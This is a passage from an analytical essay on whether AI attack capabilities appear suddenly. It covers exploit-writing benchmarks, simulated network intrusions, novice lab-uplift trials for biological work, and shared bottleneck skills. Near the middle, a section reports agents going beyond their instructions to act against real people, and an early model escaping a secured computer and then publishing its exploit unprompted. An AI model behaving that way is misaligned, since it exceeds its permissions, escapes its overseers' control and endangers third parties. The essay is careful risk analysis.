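| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at both stages, so the jump did not come from the last stage alone. If it had improved only at gaining partial control, it would have written working exploits in about 4 percent of trials, and if it had improved only at turning partial control into an exploit, in about 13 percent. Because the two improvements multiplied, it wrote working exploits in 72 percent of trials.

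Opus 5's results show that the two stages require somewhat different skills. It gained partial control slightly more often than Mythos Preview but completed the attack much less often. A tester who recorded only partial control would have rated Opus 5 as more dangerous. Mythos 5.1 produced 245 working exploits in 250 trials, which is almost the maximum score.

The 250 trials were not 250 separate problems, however, because the model could switch to any flaw in the set. Learning to exploit a single flaw could therefore bring success in every trial. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. Mythos Preview could exploit four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit just one, and not reliably. The success rate better indicates whether an attack of this kind would work, since an attacker needs only one usable flaw, but the number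 of flaws better indicates how general the skill is.

Anthropic repeated the test without the two favourite flaws, and Mythos Preview still did best. A smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, did better than it had with them. After reading a few of its transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that it had correctly picked out the two best flaws but couldn't exploit them, and that it explored the others more thoroughly once those two were gone. If so, the model's good judgment lowered its score in the original test because it lacked the skill to exploit the flaws it chose.

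These models were tested against only the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, without the browser's other defences or its *sandbox*, a barrier meant to contain the damage if that part fails. Ben Asher and colleagues thought those defences would have stopped the exploits that Opus 4.6 wrote. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote one browser exploit that escaped such sandboxes, but one example is not enough to estimate a success rate.

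### A ladder of 16 capabilities

ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, comes closer to measuring each component skill. It covers 41 since-repaired flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. V8's own sandbox stays switched on during the tests. The benchmark divides the work of writing an exploit into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the flaw to full control of the engine. Programs check each capability, so the scores don't depend on anyone's opinion.

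Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that all the Anthropic models tested could reach or trigger the flaws. Only those since Opus 4.6 made any progress inside the sandbox, and only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it, doing so for more than half the flaws. It went on to gain full control in 21 of the 41 cases. One other model on the public leaderboard had gained full control, in two cases and only with proprietary supporting software.

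All the models worked under the same conditions, with the same turn limit, and Lee and Brumley checked the results Anthropic sent them, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain the jump. The point where the older models stopped also fits the arrival of a missing skill. They got stuck at the sandbox, while Mythos Preview usually gained full control once it escaped.

But the older models hardly ever got past the sandbox, so their results don't show whether they could have done the remaining steps. If they could, escaping the sandbox was the last missing skill; otherwise, Mythos Preview gained several skills at once. Testers could find out by getting an older model past the sandbox and letting it continue from there.

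By September, Mythos 5.1 averaged about 12 of the 16 capabilities and reached full control in 222 of 410 runs, or 54 percent. The earlier figure of 21 of 41 isn't directly comparable, because it counts a flaw as exploited if any of several runs succeeded.

### Hundreds of flaws instead of a few

ExploitGym is a broader test. Researchers at four universities and research institutes, with help from AI companies, collected 898 repaired flaws from open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model gets a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to write a working exploit. The standard version turns off extra defences. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15.

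Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the benchmark creators' estimate that 60 to 70 percent of these flaws can be fully exploited. If the figure is 65 percent, Mythos Preview exploited about 27 percent of those flaws and Opus 4.6 just under 3 percent.

Mythos Preview improved on all three kinds of target, so its gain extended well beyond a few particular flaws. Pass-or-fail results can't show what caused the gain. It could have come from one new skill that every exploit needs, or from a small improvement at every step. The model may also have worked faster, which would let it get more done in two hours even if it was no better at any step.

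ExploitGym does show how workarounds can make a jump smaller. Mythos Preview's 157 exploits and Opus 4.6's 15 include only those that used the intended flaw. The models sometimes got in through a different flaw, which matters just as much to the computer's owner, and counting those exploits raises the totals to 226 and 36. Opus 4.6 used a different flaw in more than half its successes, while Mythos Preview did so in less than a third. Counting every exploit cuts the newer model's advantage from about tenfold to about sixfold, as one would expect if the weaker model relied more on workarounds.

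All three of these tests give the model a known flaw or crash to start from. Anthropic also runs models on open-source programs without telling them where the flaws are, and grades the worst result on five levels, from a simple crash to full control. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once from each of roughly 7,000 starting points. Opus 4.6 produced some 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one result at the third and none above it. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, about twice as many, plus a handful of results at the next two levels, and it achieved full control ten times.

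Ten in 7,000 is still a tiny success rate, and it may be close to useless to someone who wants to break into one particular program. But an attacker willing to accept any of the thousand or so projects in the test would have had ten ways in.

A later version of this test, with about 830 starting points, more clearly separates finding flaws from exploiting them. Three newer models found at least a crash in similar shares of trials: 80.0 percent for Mythos 5, 79.4 percent for Opus 5 and 78.7 percent for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 reached the top level 13 times, Opus 5 reached it four times and Mythos 5.1 reached it 17 times.

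Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly found that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but couldn't tell how much better it was at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched for flaws with its model, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

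Exploit writing therefore comes closest to being the last missing skill, like the phone conversation in the invented fraud. Models could already find serious flaws, and within a few months they could also exploit them. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This is Anthropic's own account of its training.

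The comparison with the fraud isn't exact, because Opus 4.6 could already write an occasional exploit. The two successes in March were an early sign of the skill, and Ben Asher and colleagues treated them as such.

### Steady growth in simulated theft

A *smart contract* is a program that holds and transfers digital money automatically. In Anthropic's smart-contract test, models look for flaws in contracts and try to steal the money in a simulation. A model's score is the value of the money it steals, and it gets eight attempts at each contract. The latest version uses 12 contracts whose real-world attacks became public after the models' training data ended.

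Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could steal about $35 million, roughly 75 percent more than the next-best model they tested. Simulated revenue doubled every 1.1 months among models before Opus 4.5 and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Growth was steadily exponential within each period, and Mythos Preview was on the later trend, not far above it.

The way the test measures harm helps explain why. Contracts differ in difficulty and in how much money they hold, so a mediocre model can still steal from the easy ones. Harm can therefore increase gradually, whereas a model either gains full control of a browser or doesn't. Allowing eight attempts also helps weaker models score early.

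Results on individual contracts still jump, even though the total is smooth. Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit all 12 contracts, and that accounted for most of its lead. Every other model failed in all eight attempts on one of the contracts, so its owners went from no danger to losing their money within one model generation.

Steady growth can also look like a jump to anyone who checks only now and then. If revenue doubles every 0.7 months, it grows almost twentyfold in three months. The trend can't continue for long on this set of contracts, because Mythos Preview has already broken into all of them and can improve only by taking more from each.

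### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The 32-step attack used as an example for the product model takes place in *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated company network. It starts with looking around the network and ends with taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then received a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved further into its development, which finished in 6 of 10.

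Both models had ten attempts on the same network with the same computing budget. Ten attempts is few enough that chance could explain some of the difference. If Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos checkpoint were equally good and finished three attempts between them, Mythos would have finished all three about one time in ten. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole rise, because no earlier model had ever finished.

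The first Mythos checkpoint apparently tended either to stop around the middle or to go on to the end. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its other seven attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

Two results suggest that some steps in the middle were much harder than others. If a system were equally reliable at every step and averaged 16 steps, it would pass each one about 95 percent of the time and finish about 22 percent of its attempts. It would finish none of ten, as Opus 4.6 did, only about one time in eleven. If a system with equal reliability at every step finished 30 percent of its attempts, its failed attempts would stop after about 12 steps on average, instead of 18.

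This is suggestive at best, because the step count partly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens, the small units of text in which models read and write. A model that fails at a step can try again until it reaches its token limit. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. If many attempts end this way, a slightly more efficient model could finish far more often without gaining any new skill.

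The results on isolated tasks support general improvement more than a single new skill. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* points out that Mythos Preview scored much the same as Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models at several levels of difficulty on AISI's isolated tasks, and stood out mainly in the long attack. Small differences in reliability would produce this pattern, and so would a better ability to connect steps. In the training experiments, a model could lack this ability even when it did every step well.

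Scores rose more gradually on another long test, a set of complete attacks from the security company Irregular. Epoch AI collected the results, in which Opus 4.8 finished 16.6 percent of runs, Mythos Preview 29.2 percent and Mythos 5 36.7 percent. Different attacks probably have different hard steps, so a model that gets past one of these steps will finish some attacks and not others. The average over a set of attacks therefore rises more smoothly than success at any single attack.

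AISI's second network, *Cooling Tower*, includes industrial equipment. The first Mythos checkpoint never finished it because it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later checkpoint finished the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also concluded from the two checkpoints that a notable jump doesn't require a new model. Someone who took the first result as the measure of Mythos Preview's ability and waited for the next release would have missed the improvement.

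These networks were easy targets because AISI gave the models access at the start, nobody was defending the networks, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside.

### When the tests become too easy

AISI's time horizons come from a different set of tasks, mostly self-contained exercises. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the earlier trend, but it is hard to say by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep older and newer models comparable. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

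When models succeed every time on a test, it can hide a jump as well as exaggerate one. In May, AISI didn't know whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one. The earlier doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so at least the older trend does not depend on one unusual result.

### Was Mythos Preview ahead of the trend?

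The AI critic Gary Marcus objected that Mythos Preview was close to trend on a general index of AI capabilities. But on Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many internal tests, progress sped up with Mythos Preview. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, the trend became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep. After testing several later models, Anthropic concluded that this was a one-time jump, after which progress continued at about its earlier rate.

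Marcus's point is a fair reply to the claim that all AI progress suddenly accelerated, but it is weak evidence about computer attack ability because one specialised skill has very little weight in a general index. A model could go from almost never writing exploits to writing them routinely while its general score rose no faster than usual.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks of computer attack and defence into a separate index, most of them tests of exploit writing. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had found the two models about equal. Epoch AI thinks they were right about the version of Mythos Preview they had looked at, an early checkpoint much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April. Much of the lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym,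 the smart-contract test and AISI's networks, so the index summarises those results and doesn't independently confirm them.

Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the existing trend, which would have reached the same level of attack ability by about November 2026. That lead is small compared with the jumps of ten years or more that AI Impacts counted, but people who had planned to spend those seven months repairing their software lost that time.

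### From none to all on a defended network

AISI spent five months building a harder network, called *Zero Energy*. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, including automatic protection on its computers, and AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports the first results. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every attempt, while both newer models succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

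This is the sharpest jump in any of the tests, but after 12 successes in a row, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

A slight improvement at every step can't easily explain a change of this size. Under the product model, a system that goes from 5 to 80 percent on a task with five or more steps has to cut its failure rate at each step by a factor of ten or more. One new skill could do that if it helped at every step, as the ability to retry did in the earlier calculation.

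Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the models formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that AISI had not seen models do such original research before. A system that can work out why something failed and try something better will get past many different obstacles. A record of where GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts stopped would make it clearer whether it lacked this ability or just used it less well.

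The test was easier than AISI had planned because an error in the network's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. All the models might have done worse without the error. But if GPT-5.6 Sol faced it too, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did better.

The success rate also does not show a gradual improvement. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100 percent, but the median time per success fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4, and the median cost fell from $429 to $168. With the newer model, an attacker could have run more than twice as many attacks for the same money.

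Attacking a real company could be harder, because Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders, one important protection was off for technical reasons, and OpenAI's usual safeguards against misuse were disabled. But AISI calls its results a floor because more computing power or human guidance could improve them. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

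### Attacks that nobody had ordered

In 2026, AI agents at several organisations went beyond their instructions in tests and acted against outside systems or people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes a case in which AISI's agents used internet access provided for a test to take sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls.

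Earlier tests had shown that models could do such things, but gave much less warning that they would do them without instructions. AISI had explicitly told Mythos Preview to attack the simulated networks. In April, however, Anthropic reported that an early version of the model, when asked to escape from a secured computer, had succeeded and then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. The company admitted that it had not known how risky these early versions were when it began using them internally, because its automated behaviour tests could not easily reproduce long sessions on networked computers.

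## Biological weapons: strong knowledge and difficult physical work

A cyberattack takes place entirely on computers, so an AI agent can attempt every step and testers can repeat the attempt hundreds of times. An attack with a biological weapon also requires physical work. Policy documents usually divide such an attack into planning, acquisition, production and delivery. The task is conjunctive at this level because an attacker must succeed at every stage, although there may be several ways to complete each one.

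An AI model can contribute knowledge, but a person, or a machine that a person controls, has to do the physical work. A new model can give better advice on the day it is released, but it doesn't improve anyone's manual skill that day.

### Scores on written tests

Models now do better than most experts on written biology tests. One widely used test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about problems in laboratory work. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts who took parts of the test averaged 22 percent, and novices with AI models scored 28 percent. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent by themselves, about as well as teams of top virologists.

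The novices beat the average expert but scored about half as high as the best models. The novices used older models, which may explain part of the gap. But a novice who asks a vague question or rejects a right answer will also do worse than the model would alone.

Other studies compare novices who have AI models with novices who have only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites one in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of computer-based tasks. In another, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a laboratory procedure. (If 10 percent succeeded without a model, about 34 percent would succeed with one.) *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this is evidence about writing a plan, not carrying it out.

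Models do less well when they have to decide what to do next in real research. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 decisions from drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which the researchers based on the laboratories' actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they had failed to use. In this they resemble the models in the training experiments that had every component skill but couldn't combine them. A person who can supply the hint may therefore get much more out of a model than a novice can. The result comes from one run per task, on a company's own benchmark.

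Developers are also starting to test more ordinary laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests based on the tidy images in scientific papers may not reflect how ambiguous real results are.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores on written tests carry over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five laboratory tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet. The other half also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

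Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and could retry each task as often as they liked. They knew the goal of each task but had to work out how to reach it without asking anyone for help. The staff who assessed their results didn't know which group had produced them.

Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled producing a virus, using one that is relatively safe to study. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for each task.

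| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better at four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Of these people, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

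Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that having a model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Based on this estimate, the models probably helped, but they may have made no difference or even slightly lowered the chance of success. They are unlikely to have raised it by a factor of more than about 2.6.

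### Why better steps need not mean more completions

If the models had improved only cell culture, by the amount in the table, completions would have risen by a quarter, from five people to about six. This assumes that the additional people who passed cell culture would then have done as well as everyone else. One person's bad luck could hide that increase. The actual gains on other tasks were also small, and success at molecular cloning was slightly lower with models.

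The results also differ from what the product model predicts. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so the success rate for virus production already includes that earlier step. Multiplying it by the rate for molecular cloning predicts that 2.2 percent of the internet group and 2.9 percent of the group with models would complete the sequence. The actual rates were higher, at 6.6 and 5.2 percent, presumably because the same able or persistent people tended to succeed at several tasks. They were still below the 12 and 16 percent that the minimum model predicts.

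This overlap affects how much a gain at each step raises completions of the whole sequence. If the models made people 1.42 times as likely to succeed at each of three tasks, completions would nearly triple if the tasks were independent, but might rise by only about 1.4 times if the same people tended to pass or fail every task. In the pooled analysis, the estimated gain for the whole core sequence was 1.32 times, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

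The trial was also too small, given how few people completed the sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the group with models to complete it. The experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the group with models to do so. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish, but the trial doesn't rule out their expectation that models would multiply completions by 2.25, because the interval for the planned comparison runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

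In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that help with some steps isn't enough. If each of seven steps has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 percent. If AI raised the chance of success on three of them to 90 percent, the total would still be only 4.6 percent. That supports her point, but it is also about six times the original chance, which matters if many people try. Her 50 percent is only an illustration, and one capable person might complete most of the steps, as in the trial.

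The trial covered only part of the production stage. Hong and colleagues gave participants the materials and the laboratory, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into a single project, so completing the core sequence doesn't show that a novice could carry out a whole project. But participants had only eight weeks and couldn't pay or recruit anyone, as a real attacker might.

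### Can hands-on skill be written down?

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people gain through experience and find hard to put into words. If some required steps depend on it, a novice could still be unable to do those steps even with a model that can provide everything in print.

Scholars who study past weapons programmes have made the strongest case for this view. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued from the history of several programmes that expertise stays with the people and teams who developed it, and that documents alone don't transfer it. One of her cases was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. The cult killed people with a chemical weapon instead, so a group that lacks the skill to make one weapon can still attack with another.

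Olvera makes a similar argument about ordinary laboratory work in *Tacit Knowledge*. She writes that biologists learn as apprentices, by watching someone skilled and failing repeatedly under that person's guidance. Written instructions have existed for decades, so a tool that finds them faster would not remove the main difficulty.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, they argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because models can put into words much of what makes technical work succeed. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to make an explosive. They also questioned three 2024 models about a difficult biological procedure and judged their guidance accurate. They concluded that models could already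 guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also thinks models can substitute for knowledge that once took decades to acquire.

The evidence on both sides is limited. The historical programmes failed or struggled before anyone could consult an AI model at every step, so they are weak evidence about what is possible now. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote but not the work of a person following it. The case of a man who made an explosive is only indirect evidence about biology.

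The trial has some evidence for both sides. More than half of the participants with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, although Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. So some hands-on skill can be learned without a teacher in eight weeks. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show things that are hard to describe.

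Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use “tacit knowledge” to describe skills that have little in common. By their estimate, a person can learn simple manual techniques in weeks without supervision and a whole procedure in weeks to months, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They believe that some dangerous outcomes require only the basic skills. All three work at SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the Virology Capabilities Test. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, though most of those students had teachers.

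The two sides could agree on how long each skill takes to learn and still disagree about the danger, because they disagree about which skills making a biological weapon requires. Researchers can hardly settle that question in public without helping an attacker.

### Bad advice as well as unskilled hands

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the trial's records of molecular cloning, which began with choices that participants could make on paper before any physical work. They found that only 29 people in the group with models had made choices that could have worked. The original analysis counted 56 who requested the right materials, but the participants' notebooks showed that many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the physical part was as high as 41 percent,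 compared with 21 percent under the original count. The lower figure had made it seem that a lack of physical skill stopped most of the people who requested the right materials.

Some of the wrong choices followed wrong advice from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They think a new trial could show a larger benefit.

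As a rough estimate, if all 60 people who requested materials had made workable choices and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12. If completions of the core sequence had risen in the same proportion, about eight of the 77 would have finished it instead of four. These estimates are probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. So correcting the advice could at most roughly double the completion rate, to about 10 percent, and most novices would still fail.

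The skill that appears to be missing may therefore partly be one that the model's developer can supply. About half of the novices who got as far as requesting materials had made choices that could not work, but a tester who saw only the 12 successes might have concluded that novices needed months of practice.

Who receives the advice also matters. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often can't. The participants who used models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than complete novices. The trial can't test this because the researchers admitted only people with very little experience.

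### How developers have rated their models

OpenAI first rated a model "High" for biological and chemical risk in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. A model meets that standard if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, and that it was applying the rating and the stronger safeguards that come with it as a precaution. The laboratory trial was still under way, so OpenAI could not have used its result.

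The trial makes a very large benefit to novices in mid-2025 less likely, but a smaller one could still matter, so the trial doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. In a METR post, a researcher who worked on the trial explains why companies were in this position. They had been able to cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests as a reason to rule out serious risk. Once models outscored the experts, those tests could no longer rule it out, but they didn't show that the risk was real either.

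Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns significant help with known weapons, and the higher one concerns novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Anthropic was judging its own models, and its conclusion doesn't show how often anyone could complete the four stages with the models' help.

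A change in rating from one model to the next is also poor evidence of a jump in ability. The company has to rate each model as either above or below a threshold, so even steady improvement will produce a sudden change in rating. A precautionary rating also depends partly on how much uncertainty the company will accept.

### Will the danger grow more gradually than in computer attack?

CSIS expects most dangerous capabilities to emerge "less dramatically and less evenly" than cyberattack capabilities. Developers can train models on code more easily than on biology, because biological work requires materials, equipment and experiments that give slower feedback.

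For novices, the evidence so far fits this view. With Mythos Preview, results on the Firefox test went from almost no working exploits to success in most trials. But novices using models that outscored virologists on written tests showed no clear rise in completed laboratory work. They lacked some skills that they needed to have themselves, and a new model can't supply those all at once.

The view is less convincing for people who already have the physical skills. CSIS itself compares an attacker's resources to a ladder, on which a well-equipped laboratory starts with many more rungs than a novice. In an invented example, better advice raises the success rate of the knowledge part of a task from 20 to 90 percent. For a novice who succeeds at the physical part 10 percent of the time, the overall success rate rises from 2 to 9 percent. For a trained person who succeeds at it 80 percent of the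 time, the overall rate rises from 16 to 72 percent. An experienced scientist would need less of the advice, so the real rise would be smaller, but a model improvement that modestly raises a novice's chances can still cause a jump in a trained person's.

CSIS gives an example of how much AI can help experts. Researchers used AI to generate thousands of complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, tested nearly 300, and found 16 that worked. They also needed specially adapted models, laboratory screening and their own expertise. General-purpose agents may make such specialised software easier to use. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that the agents could take the first steps in operating this software, and recommended testing whether agents can also use it for design.

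Automation could weaken the physical barrier too. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 planned the details of more than 36,000 experiments and a robotic laboratory carried them out. People chose the goal, set the limits and improved some of the materials. A laboratory like this can replace manual skill for the procedures it supports, but its owner decides who may use it and for what, and can refuse access just as a supplier can refuse a suspicious order for DNA.

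Harm may rise suddenly even if capability grows gradually. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from October 2026, reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, obtained materials or released a pathogen on its own initiative. This is good evidence that such events are uncommon, but much weaker evidence about how close anyone is to being able to cause one, because few people try.

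A sudden improvement in biological work would also be harder to notice than one in cyberattacks, where testers can run a new model on the same flaws within days. According to METR's post, four new frontier models came out during the laboratory trial. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the best public measurement of novices' physical work with AI is still based on models from mid-2025.

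## Skills that several dangers are waiting for

A *shared bottleneck skill* is a missing skill that holds back several hazards. Suppose an AI system works well for an hour and then loses track of what it is doing. This weakness stops it from running a day-long fraud, breaking into a large network, or finishing a research project. If nothing else stops it, fixing that one fault will let it do all three.

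If the system also can't write exploits, the new version gains only two of the three abilities. A new skill makes a danger possible only if nothing else is missing, so even a skill that many dangers need may make few of them possible when it arrives.

The table below applies this to leading AI agents in late 2026, on the assumption that users have full access to them. "Evidence" marks a gap that tests or real attempts have shown, and "assumed" marks a guess. A dash means the task doesn't seem to need the skill or agents seem to have enough of it.

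| Danger | Sustained work | Error recovery | Reliability | Memory and learning | Ordinary software | Other things missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a company while its security staff are watching | – | – | assumed | – | – | none known |
| Running a fraud from first contact to payment | – | – | – | assumed | assumed | none known |
| Doing AI research without people | evidence | evidence | evidence | assumed | – | judgment (evidence) |
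| Guiding a novice through making a biological weapon | – | – | evidence | – | – | manual skill (evidence), materials (assumed) |
| Keeping itself running for months outside its developer's control | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed | assumed | money, computers and a reason to do it (assumed) |
| **Dangers that need the skill** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | |
| **Dangers released if it arrived alone** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

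The dashes in the first row are based on results from AISI's hardened network, where agents worked for many hours and repaired their own tools, though no security staff were watching. The evidence on biology comes from wrong advice that models gave novices in 2025, but newer models no longer make some of those mistakes.

Four of the five dangers need better reliability, but that improvement alone would make only one of them possible, and even that depends on an assumption. The fraud still needs two skills, so it would become possible only once both arrive.

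### Sustained work and METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of sustained work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates them. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent six times per task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time. The 50 percent horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50 percent. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

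In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gave a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its own tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

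Horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. METR (2026) gives the formula that connects them:

$$T_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here *T* with the subscript *p* is the horizon at success rate *p*, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's 2025 data, each doubling of a task's length divided the odds of success by about 1.8. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and about 2.3 doublings reduce those to even odds. The 80 percent horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reported the same ratio.

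The 50 percent horizon is the better guide for a fraudster who can retry after failing, and the 80 or 99 percent horizon is better for a spy who gets only one attempt.

### What the horizons leave out

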